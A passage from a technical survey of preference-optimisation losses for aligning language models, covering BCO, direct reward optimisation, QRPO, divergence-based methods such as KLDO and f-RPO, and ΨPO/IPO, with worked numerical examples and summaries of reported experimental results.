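Its derivative is σ(t) − q, so the minimum is at

t = log( q/(1 − q) ).

The logistic loss is lowest at t = 0.04 for 51% approval and at t = 4.60 for 99% approval, whereas KTO's loss has no minimum at any finite t in either case. Unlike KTO's loss, the logistic loss on a label that contradicts the model has no upper limit, so as t grows, the minority's labels eventually add more to the loss than the majority's labels remove.

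Setting β log(π/π_ref) + c(x) equal to the logarithm of the odds q/(1 − q) gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) ( q/(1 − q) )^(1/β) exp(−c(x)/β),

where c(x) must take the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy has the form of a posterior. If people approve with probability σ(r), the odds are exp(r) and the policy is exactly π*. In the three-response example, approval rates of 0.500, 0.731 and 0.881 have odds of 1, e and e², so β = 1 gives (0.279, 0.379, 0.343) again. How often people labelled each response makes no difference, because every response can reach its own minimum at the same time.

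A finite minimum still requires disagreement. If a response has a single label, or everyone agrees about it, its odds are zero or infinite.

### BCO: one shift for every prompt

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, uses the logistic loss with a single shift δ in place of the constant:

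L_BCO = −E₊[ log σ(r̂ − δ) ] − E₋[ w(x) log σ(δ − r̂) ].

The shift δ is halfway between the average implicit reward of the desirable examples, E₊[r̂], and that of the undesirable examples, E₋[r̂], so δ = (E₊[r̂] + E₋[r̂])/2. Training tracks it with a moving average.

The weight w(x) corrects for differences between the prompts of desirable and undesirable examples. If a model writes well and codes badly, most of its thumbs-up will come from writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down from coding prompts. A classifier could then separate the two groups by topic alone. BCO therefore multiplies the loss on each undesirable example by w(x) = p₊(x)/p₋(x), where p₊ and p₋ are the frequencies of the prompt among desirable and undesirable examples. A logistic regression on embeddings from a small text-embedding model estimates this ratio.

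At the minimum for one prompt, r̂ − δ equals log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), the log-ratio of the response's frequencies in the two groups. This differs from the log-odds of approval only by a constant, so the ideal policy is the posterior above. BCO's shift is exactly right if KL(p₊‖p₋) equals KL(p₋‖p₊). In the example, with equal numbers of labels on each response, these divergences are 0.314 and 0.295, and the shift is wrong by only about 0.01. The error can be larger across prompts, because Z(x) varies with the prompt while δ is fixed.

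Jung and colleagues justify the loss by proving that it is an upper bound on the DPO loss. For a winner and a loser, let a = r̂_w − δ and b = δ − r̂_l. Then

(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b)) = 1 + e^(−(a+b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b).

The logarithm of the left side is the logistic loss on the two responses, and the logarithm of 1 + e^(−(a+b)) is the DPO loss, in which δ cancels. The logistic loss is larger because of the last two terms, whose sum is smallest when δ is halfway between the two implicit rewards. If both implicit rewards are −3, the DPO loss is 0.69, while the logistic loss is 3.10 without a shift and 1.39 with the best shift.

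However, an upper bound can have its minimum at a different point. Suppose annotators compare every pair in the example equally often, and a developer relabels winners as desirable and losers as undesirable. Responses 1, 2 and 3 then win 19.4%, 50% and 80.6% of their comparisons. The log-odds are −1.42, 0 and 1.42, so BCO learns reward gaps of 1.42 instead of 1. With β = 1, its ideal policy is (0.168, 0.349, 0.483), whereas DPO's is (0.279, 0.379, 0.343).

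The experiments used StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on two paired datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge. The logistic loss without a shift did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved results for both models on both datasets, and the shifted loss beat DPO in two of the four combinations. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, KTO improved on supervised training by only about half as much as DPO did.

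### Direct reward optimisation: a learned constant

Training can also find the constant. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, give each response a numerical reward r and train a second network V(x) alongside the policy. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), minimises

L_DRO = ½ E[ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) )² ].

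The loss is zero when π_θ is π* and V(x) is β log Z(x), which is 0.767 in the example. This is the only solution if the data cover every response that the reference policy can produce, because a zero loss makes the policy equal to π_ref exp((r − V)/β), and only one value of V makes these probabilities sum to one. The two networks therefore need no explicit link.

If every prompt has only one response, the training loss can be zero even though the policy has learned nothing, because V(x) can equal that response's reward while the policy stays at π_ref. Learning then depends on V generalising across prompts instead of memorising them. The experiments use UltraFeedback, which often has several responses to a prompt, so they do not fully test this case.

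An incorrect V distorts the policy most when β is small. Richemond and colleagues bound the error in log π by an expression proportional to 1/β. In the example, suppose V is fixed at zero and the data contain each response equally often. With β = 1, the policy becomes (0.301, 0.359, 0.340), which is close to π*. With β = 0.1, it becomes (0.07, 0.33, 0.60), although π* gives response 3 a probability above 0.999.

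If the reward is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, the squared loss fits the average label, so the approval share serves as the reward. The next table compares the ideal policies for approval shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, assuming the constant is right.

| Loss | Reward learned | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(q/(1 − q)) | (0.160, 0.280, 0.560) | (0.000, 0.000, 1.000) |
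| Squared | q | (0.505, 0.341, 0.153) | (0.013, 0.128, 0.859) |

Both policies are posteriors, but the same β gives a much weaker penalty with the logistic loss, because log-odds cover a wider range than shares.

Replacing V with its best value for the current policy removes it from the loss, but training then needs at least two responses per prompt. The loss becomes the variance of r − r̂ over responses to the same prompt, which cannot be estimated from one response. With two responses, the loss depends on the difference between their values of r − r̂, so training again relies on pairwise comparisons.

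Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. With the language model PaLM 2 as judge, DRO's answers beat KTO's in 63.4% of comparisons for the smaller model and 57.5% for the larger. DRO trained on the numerical rewards, while KTO used only labels showing whether a reward was above the batch average, so part of DRO's advantage may come from richer data. The best β for KTO was the largest of the three tested, so a larger one might have done better.

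Other runs compared ways of representing V. After 10,000 steps, the policy beat the supervised model 76.6% of the time when the policy and V had separate networks and V took multiple values per batch. Using one value for the whole batch reduced this win rate to 72.1%, which is some evidence that a shared constant hurts performance. When the policy and V shared one network, still with multiple values, the win rate was 55.5%.

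### Quantile rewards: a constant known in advance

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, so it depends only on the distribution of their rewards. Estimating it by sampling fails when β is small, because rare high-reward responses dominate the average. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates that with β = 0.1 and normally distributed rewards, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

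Their method, QRPO, replaces the reward with its quantile F(x, y), the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than y. If rewards are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt. The constant is then an elementary integral,

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(s/β) ds = β( exp(1/β) − 1 ),

and the loss needs neither a second response nor a second network:

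L_QRPO = E[ ( F(x, y) − β log Z − β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) )² ].

The optimal policy is π_ref exp(F/β)/Z. With β = 0.1, Z is about 2,202, so the best response becomes about ten times as probable as before. Only responses better than about 77% of the reference policy's output become more probable. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the optimal policy as an approximation to best-of-N sampling with N = 1/β + 1, in which a model generates N responses and keeps the best. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy's responses have an average quantile of 0.90, compared with 0.917 for the best of 11.

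Quantiles discard the size of reward differences, so QRPO favours the best response to a prompt as strongly when the others are almost as good as when they are useless. The advantage is that β means the same thing for every prompt and reward model. The quantile also depends on the reference policy, so resetting the reference between rounds changes the reward. Training in stages therefore fails the order test unless the developer keeps the original quantiles.

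A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is not continuous. If people would approve of a share a of the reference policy's responses to a prompt, the two labels have quantiles of 1 and 1 − a, and

Z(x) = a exp(1/β) + (1 − a) exp((1 − a)/β).

The constant again varies with the prompt, and computing it requires an estimate of a. Matrenok and colleagues include a version for rewards that take only a few values, but their main method needs a scoring model or a program that can rate new responses, which ordinary user feedback does not provide.

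They trained 225 models with each of four methods. REBEL fits differences in reward between two responses. SimPO is a variant of DPO that uses average log-probability per token and no reference model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Mistral-7B.

| Training | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
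|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO led or tied in every column, though often narrowly. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, QRPO scored 32.7% and DPO scored 30.2%, a difference about as large as their combined standard deviations.

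The best QRPO models on Magpie-Air estimated each quantile from a single reference response. The estimate is therefore 1 if the training response scored at least as high as the reference response, and 0 otherwise. Training still involves a second response, but it enters through the reward rather than the loss.

### Losses as estimates of a divergence

Another way to understand these losses is to ask what their minimum values measure. In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider the distribution D₊ of desirable examples and the distribution D₋ of undesirable ones. An f-divergence between them is the solution to a maximisation problem,

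D_f(D₊, D₋) = max over T of E₊[T] − E₋[f*(T)], with f*(s) = max over u of su − f(u).

The function T scores each example, and the best T is f′(D₊/D₋). Computing T from the implicit reward and changing the sign turns the problem into a loss for a language model. The lowest possible loss then measures how far apart the two distributions are.

| Method | Lowest possible loss | Divergence between D₊ and D₋ |
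|---|---|---|
| KTO, with equal weights | 1 − D | Total variation |
| BCO | log 4 − D | Jensen–Shannon, with the f given for f-DPO |
| KLDO | −D | KL(D₊‖D₋) |

Haldar and colleagues designed KLDO, the KL-divergence optimiser, from this theory. Its loss is

L_KLDO = −E₊[r̂] + log E₋[exp(r̂)].

KLDO needs no shift when there is only one prompt, because adding the same number to every implicit reward changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts. Its optimum is then π_ref(D₊/D₋)^(1/β), renormalised, as with BCO. A constant that varies between prompts does not cancel, because the second average covers all prompts together.

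The f in this theory compares two sets of data, whereas the f in f-DPO measures how far the policy is from the reference model and so determines the penalty. All three methods keep the reverse-KL implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), so calling BCO a Jensen–Shannon method does not mean that it penalises Jensen–Shannon divergence from the reference.

The theorem also lets the implicit reward take any value, although policy probabilities must sum to one. With approval shares of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and equal numbers of labels, the total variation between D₊ and D₋ is 0.417, so the theorem puts KTO's lowest loss at 0.583. KTO's ideal policy always returns response 3, because weighting the two groups equally raises the approval threshold to 0.6. The average implicit reward then equals that of response 3, so t = 0 and the loss is 0.79.

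The minimum of DPO's loss does not correspond to any standard divergence. In a simulation with two bell curves, Haldar and colleagues found that DPO's measure stopped growing before the others as the curves moved apart. They expect this to limit DPO in safety training, where good and bad responses differ greatly. But a loss can measure distance poorly and still lead to a good policy. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning by treating a model's above-average responses as desirable and the rest as undesirable. It reports better results than GRPO on mathematics, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

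### f-RPO: from two groups to a ranking

In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) extend the theory to ranked responses. Their method, f-RPO, uses each ranking of k responses to build both distributions. It picks a rank i with probability ρ(i) proportional to k − i and counts that response as desirable. It then picks a lower rank j with probability w(j|i) proportional to j − i and counts that response as undesirable. The loss averages over all these choices:

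L_f-RPO = −E[ Σ_i ρ(i) ( g(r̂_i) − Σ_{j>i} w(j|i) f*(g(r̂_j)) ) ].

The increasing function g keeps the score within the range where f* is finite. For five responses, the total weights are as follows.

| Rank | Desirable weight | Undesirable weight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 |

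The main theorem states that the lowest loss is −D_f(D₊, D₋) and that the optimal policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( g⁻¹(f′(R))/β ), with R = D₊/D₋.

The version called "reverse KL" uses f(u) = −log u, and its exponent is log(R)/β. The same f gives forward KL in f-DPO, where u is a ratio of policies rather than data distributions. A second theorem shows that the implicit rewards never reverse the true order of the responses, and that a small enough β makes the policy's probabilities follow that order too.

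Suppose the data are Plackett–Luce rankings of the three example responses. R is then 0.218, 1.097 and 5.164, and log R is −1.52, 0.09 and 1.64. These values put the responses in the right order, but the gaps between them are about 1.6 instead of 1, so f-RPO, unlike Plackett–Luce DPO, does not recover the reward.

The proof assumes that the implicit reward can equal log R exactly, without a normalising constant. With β = 0.1, the unnormalised probabilities in the example would sum to more than a million. Renormalising them gives response 3 a probability above 99.999%, but the policy that minimises the loss gives the three responses probabilities of about 0, 0.14 and 0.86. f-RPO therefore still has a problem with the constant that a comparison would cancel, even though every ranking contains several responses to the same prompt.

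The formula has a further problem with total variation, whose f′ is −½ when R is below 1 and ½ when R is above 1. Responses 2 and 3 therefore get the same value despite their very different ratios. The paper's g is σ(r̂)/2, which lies strictly between 0 and ½. The implicit reward would have to be infinite for g to reach ½, and no implicit reward gives −½, so the formula has no value for response 1.

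Minimising the loss directly gives a clearer answer. Each response contributes (D₋ − D₊)σ(r̂)/2, which is KTO's loss with a reference point of zero. The ideal implicit reward is therefore plus infinity if R is above 1 and minus infinity if R is below 1. The lower limit of the loss is minus half the total variation, because g covers only half of the range the theorem requires. When the probabilities must sum to one, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 is about (0, 0.06, 0.94).

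### How f-RPO performs

Haldar and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt from models of different abilities and ranked them with a reward model. They kept only prompts with clear gaps between neighbouring ranks, which left 1,675 for training. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they measured how well a trained model's probabilities per token reproduced the ranking of new responses, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. "Top response" is how often the model gave the best response the highest score.

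| Training | Qwen 1.5B, correlation | Qwen 1.5B, top response (%) | Qwen 7B, correlation | Qwen 7B, top response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.043 | 20.3 | 0.439 | 29.3 |
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 0.047 | 24.7 | 0.453 | 30.5 |
| Mallows | 0.039 | 24.1 | 0.467 | 29.8 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.154 | 27.3 | 0.483 | 29.8 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.129 | 26.7 | 0.486 | 28.4 |

f-RPO has a clear advantage on the smaller model. On the larger one, it reproduces the whole ranking better than Plackett–Luce DPO but does not identify the best response more often. The total-variation version identifies the best response less often than the untrained model does.

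For generated answers, GPT-4.1-mini compared each trained model with its own starting point on AlpacaEval prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Training | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce DPO | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| Mallows | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

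These are large gains over Plackett–Luce DPO, but the starting models had no instruction training and were easy to beat. In the published samples, a starting model replies to a simple question with an unrelated one, and Plackett–Luce DPO models repeat a token until they reach the length limit. The win rates are not adjusted for length. All the methods used the same learning rate and β, although equal values of β do not mean equal penalties under different losses.

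Stopping training early helps explain why total variation can do well even though its ideal rewards are unbounded. Every implicit reward starts at zero, where σ is almost a straight line, so the first updates push each response in proportion to its entry in the last column of the table of weights. These updates distinguish all five ranks, even though the ideal policy depends heavily on which side of 1 each ratio lies. One pass through the data in batches of 16 takes only about 105 updates, so the model stays far from the extremes.

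This explains why total variation is usable, but not why it beats Plackett–Luce DPO, whose first updates have almost the same proportions (0.40, 0.28, 0.11, −0.14 and −0.64 on the same scale). The two losses diverge only later in training, when total variation, like KTO, gives less weight to responses with very high or very low implicit rewards. The reverse-KL version did about as well, even though it gives preferred responses more weight as their implicit rewards fall.

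A comparison of six divergences on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also suggests that the ideal policy matters little at this stage. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon have the same ideal reward, log R, but their correlations with the true ranking were 0.165 and 0.104. Total variation has an infinite ideal reward, yet its correlation fell between theirs, at 0.149.

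## Maximising the probability of being preferred to a fixed opponent

Rankings, ties and single labels change the feedback that DPO learns from, but the theory still assigns every response a reward that does not depend on the alternatives. Real preferences may not fit such rewards. Suppose people prefer response a to b, b to c, and c to a, each in 90% of comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that such cycles occur when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, accuracy might favour a over b, while clarity favours b over c and brevity favours c over a.

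Under the Bradley–Terry model, no reward function can reproduce the cycle. A win rate of 90% requires a reward difference of log 9, about 2.20, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 6.59. But r_a − r_b, r_b − r_c and r_c − r_a always add up to zero. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, and so predicts a 50% win rate in every comparison.

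*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the objective in terms of preference probabilities instead of rewards. The policy is trained to produce responses that people prefer to those of a fixed opponent.

### The objective and its optimum

Let p(y ≻ y′|x) be the probability that a person prefers y to y′, with p = ½ when the two are identical. Let μ be the policy that supplies the opponent's responses, and let Ψ be any non-decreasing function. For each prompt, ΨPO maximises

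E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′|x) ) ] − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where τ is the penalty strength. Averaging over the opponent's responses first gives each response a score,

g(x, y) = E_{y′∼μ}[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′|x) ) ].

Because μ stays fixed during training, so does g. The objective is then E_π[g] − τ KL(π‖π_ref), which is the RLHF objective with g in place of the reward. The derivation of the closed form therefore applies without change, and

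π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( g(x, y)/τ ) / Z(x).

For a finite set of responses with finite scores, this optimum is unique. If the opponent changed with the policy, g would change too, and the formula would no longer give a direct solution.

DPO corresponds to one choice of Ψ. Let Ψ be the logit, log(q/(1 − q)), which is the inverse of σ, and suppose that preferences follow Bradley–Terry. Then Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) is just r(y) − r(y′), and

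g(y) = r(y) − E_μ[r].

The second term is the same for every response, so Z(x) absorbs it and the optimum is the usual π_ref exp(r/τ)/Z regardless of the opponent.

Azar and colleagues also show that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model of preferences is wrong, as long as some finite reward minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. Both methods then optimise for the same best-fitting reward.

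### How DPO's penalty loses its hold

The logit has no upper limit. If a prompt has two responses and people always prefer y₁, the logit is infinite, and the optimal policy gives y₂ zero probability however large the penalty weight τ is.

Small datasets can produce this situation even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer y₁ and a dataset contains three independent labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour y₁. With one label per pair, the observed preference is always unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that f-DPO has the same problem. If every prompt has two responses and one label, the policy that minimises the loss does not depend on the reference policy.

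Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less from this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite even when fitting the labels exactly would require infinite ones. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early.

The logit also gives a lot of weight to small gains near certainty. Raising a preference probability from 0.98 to about 0.987 adds as much to the objective as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60.

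A bounded Ψ avoids both problems. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q, so g(y) is the response's win rate against the opponent, p(y ≻ μ). Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). Suppose again that people always prefer y₁ to y₂, and let μ and π_ref both be uniform. The win rates are 3/4 and 1/4, because the opponent gives the same response half of the time and a tie counts as half a win. The optimal probability of y₁ is then σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. As τ grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference.

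### The IPO loss

One could estimate every response's win rate and use it as the reward in reinforcement learning. IPO avoids this extra stage, as DPO does. For a policy π, define the difference in log-ratios

h_π(y, y′) = log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x)/π_ref(y′|x) ).

The closed form implies that at the optimum

h_π*(y, y′) = ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) )/τ,

because log Z(x) cancels in the difference. A natural loss is therefore the average squared gap between h_π and the right-hand side, over pairs that come from μ. The obstacle is that a dataset contains labels for individual pairs and not win rates against μ.

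Azar and colleagues show that one label can take the place of both win rates. Let I be 1 if the annotator prefers y and 0 otherwise, and consider the loss E[(h_π(y, y′) − I/τ)²]. When we expand the squares in the two losses, the h² terms are the same and the terms without π do not matter, so only the averages of h times the target need to agree. Write s(y) for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), so that h = s(y) − s(y′). If y and y′ are independent draws from μ, then

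E[h I] = E[s(y) p(y ≻ μ)] − E[s(y′)(1 − p(y′ ≻ μ))] = E_μ[ (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1) s(y) ].

The average of h times the difference in win rates gives the same expression, because μ's win rate against itself is one half. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant.

Each labelled pair provides two examples, one in each order. The winner comes first in one, with I = 1, and second in the other, with I = 0. Averaging their losses gives

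½[ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²),

where h = h_π(y_w, y_l). Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss,

L_IPO = E[ ( h_π(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )² ].

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser widens, whereas IPO's is smallest at a gap of 1/(2τ) and rises beyond it. When a share q of people prefer y₁ to y₂ and there are no other responses, the two possible labels have targets of opposite sign, and IPO's loss is smallest at h = (q − ½)/τ. A disadvantage of the squared loss is that its gradient with respect to h keeps growing as a wrong label contradicts the policy more strongly, while DPO's levels off.

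The theory requires independent draws, which limits its use in practice. If a developer samples several responses and keeps only the best and worst, the two responses are no longer independent draws from one policy, and the loss need not recover win rates against any μ.

Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single minimum if μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses and the policy can be any distribution over them. The loss is a convex quadratic in the policy's logits, and it is flat only along the direction that adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged. As a function of a neural network's parameters, the loss may have other local minima.

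In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi credit ΨPO to Azar and colleagues but define it differently, as a loss E[Ψ(βh_π(y_w, y_l))] with no opponent, where Ψ is a convex function of the implicit reward gap. In their notation, DPO has Ψ(z) = −log σ(z) and IPO has Ψ(z) = (z − 1)². In the original objective, Ψ acts on a preference probability and is the logit for DPO and the identity for IPO. The survey's target for IPO is h = 1/β, so its β corresponds to 2τ in the original IPO loss. Hu and colleagues call the family of convex losses generalised preference optimisation.

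### The bandit examples

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small "bandit" problems, in which a policy chooses among a few responses without a prompt. In the first, the data compare each pair of three responses once, and y₁ beats y₂ and y₃ while y₂ beats y₃. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO ended up always choosing y₁ at every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when τ was larger. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the closed form gives IPO probabilities of about (0.45, 0.32, 0.23).

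They also list the other possible outcome of three comparisons, a cycle, but do not test it. In a cycle, every response has one win and one loss, so neither method would move from the reference policy.

In another example, one response, y₃, never wins. DPO reduced its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO reduced it gradually as τ fell. The dataset in the paper appears to be incomplete, because it contains only two opposite comparisons between y₁ and y₂. These cancel, so neither loss would change the probability of y₃. If the missing entry is a loss by y₃ to y₂, the result makes sense. DPO would reduce the probability of y₃ to zero, and IPO with a uniform reference would reduce it to 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1.

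The last example has four responses, and the first three form a cycle. Each entry in the table is the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.498 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.378 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.438 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.688 |

Azar and colleagues report that, at τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄, which beats every other response, while DPO favoured y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% win rate of y₁ over y₂, which corresponds to a very large reward difference. This explanation fails if all pairs are equally common, because the Bradley–Terry fit then ranks responses by their average win rates, and y₄ also has the highest reward under DPO, by about 0.85. The reported difference must come from something else in the experiment, such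 as unequal numbers of comparisons or incomplete training.

The examples show that IPO keeps the penalty effective when labels are unanimous, but the paper leaves the question of whether IPO trains better language models to future work.

### Cyclic preferences and the choice of opponent

The optimum for the cycle of a, b and c depends on the opponent. Let the opponent return a, b and c with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The win rate of a is

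0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.58,

and the same calculation gives 0.30 for b and 0.62 for c. The next table compares three opponents, with π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and τ = 1 throughout.

| Opponent μ | Win rates of a, b and c | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.58, 0.30, 0.62 | (0.645, 0.244, 0.112) |
| Uniform | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.38, 0.70, 0.42 | (0.537, 0.370, 0.093) |

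People's preferences are the same in every row. The best response is c against an opponent that mostly returns a, and b against one that mostly returns c. All three responses are equally good against a uniform opponent, so the optimal policy is the reference policy at any τ. When Ψ is the identity, the opponent matters even if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, but it can change only the sizes of the gaps between win rates, because a response with a higher reward has a higher win rate against every opponent.

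Developers rarely choose the opponent μ deliberately. In the IPO loss, μ is whatever policy generated the responses in the dataset. Hu and colleagues treat the reference policy as the typical choice but note that the theory does not require this. If the dataset contains many near-copies of one response, responses that beat it will have higher win rates.

Weakening the penalty shows why a high win rate against a fixed opponent can be a poor goal. Against the first opponent in the table, the optimal policy at τ = 0.01 returns c about 90% of the time. Response c wins 62% of comparisons with that opponent but loses 90% of comparisons with b.

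The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes IPO as "preference model free", since its derivation does not assume Bradley–Terry. However, the win rates do not preserve the cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the cycle using pairs from the first opponent predicts that a beats b 78% of the time, c beats b 81% of the time and c beats a 54% of the time. These predictions contain no cycle, and two of them are far from the true probabilities, yet they give exactly the same win rates of 0.58, 0.30 and 0.62. The Bradley–Terry fit always matches each response's total number of wins, and IPO's optimum depends only on these totals. IPO can therefore learn from cyclic preferences without inconsistency, but it learns the same policy as if people had consistently ranked c above a and a above b.

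DPO on the same pairs gives a different policy, (0.747, 0.104, 0.149) at β = 1, because it uses the fitted rewards instead of the win rates. ΨPO with the logit gives a third policy, (0.760, 0.082, 0.158). DPO and ΨPO with the logit would give identical policies if preferences followed Bradley–Terry.

### The win rate as evidence

The optimum keeps the form of a posterior, which multiplies each response's prior probability under π_ref by exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ) and renormalises. Training in stages also passes the order test if the opponent is the same in every round, because the exponents add. In the cycle with the first opponent, two rounds at τ = 1 give (0.682, 0.195, 0.123), the same as one round at τ = 0.5. If the developer replaces the opponent with the newly trained policy after the first round, the win rates change and the result is (0.674, 0.195, 0.130).

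IPO changes what the evidence means. The factor for a response now depends on how likely the response is to be preferred to a particular opponent, rather than on a reward that belongs to the response itself, as it does under Bradley–Terry. The factor may not measure which of a, b and c is best, because there may be no fact about which is best.

IPO's factor, exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ), is not the probability of winning, and it is a likelihood only in the weaker sense that applied to exp(r/β). A posterior conditioned on a win would multiply π_ref by p(y ≻ μ) itself. When μ is the reference policy, one can sample from that posterior by drawing two responses, asking a person which is better and keeping the winner. In the cycle this gives (0.696, 0.180, 0.124), compared with (0.645, 0.244, 0.112) for IPO at τ = 1.

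In one respect, more can be recovered from the optimal policy under IPO than under DPO. The average win rate of μ against itself is ½, which fixes the constant that the reparameterisation leaves unknown. If μ is known, the optimal policy therefore determines every response's actual win rate, not just the differences between win rates. It does not determine the individual preference probabilities, since the cycle and the Bradley–Terry fit lead to the same policy.

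### Ratios and distance from the reference

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that IPO does not really keep a policy close to the reference. The loss depends only on ratios between the probabilities of responses, so doubling the probabilities of both responses in a pair leaves h unchanged, even if the extra probability comes from responses that are not in the data. They argue that real datasets almost never contain enough comparisons to determine the whole policy, so the loss has many minima and the penalty fails.

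The objection is correct, but it does not contradict the uniqueness theorem, which assumes that μ covers every response the reference policy can produce. Azar and colleagues show that uniqueness fails without this assumption, as it does for DPO when a response never appears in the comparisons. The objection also qualifies the claim in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) that developers can train IPO to convergence without early stopping. IPO's finite target keeps the gap within a labelled pair from growing forever, but it does not control responses outside the data.

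To fix the problem, Jiang and colleagues add a separate penalty. One term of their loss raises the winner's share of the pair's combined probability, π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)), and the other is a supervised loss on the data used to train the reference policy. The supervised term approximates a forward-KL penalty and acts on the whole distribution, but with it the optimum no longer has the closed form of ΨPO.

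### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

A policy that meets a fixed target exactly can also leave the losing response more probable than the winner. This happens when the reference policy makes the loser more than exp(1/(2τ)) times as probable as the winner. At τ = 0.1 the threshold is about 148, and the ratio for long responses can easily exceed it because small differences at each token multiply.

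Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, study this problem mainly for DPO. They prove that DPO ranks a pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc), where c is the reference policy's log-odds in favour of the loser. They give an analogous result for IPO. With β = 0.1 and c = 50, the DPO loss has to fall from 0.693 to 0.007 before the order changes. In their experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss was lowest.

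With one label per pair, DPO would eventually correct every such pair because its ideal gap is infinite, whereas IPO may not, even with perfect training. This is because IPO was designed to give the reference policy lasting influence. A better response can also be less probable than a worse one at the exact RLHF optimum, as in the three-response example. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

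### Three requirements for a preference loss

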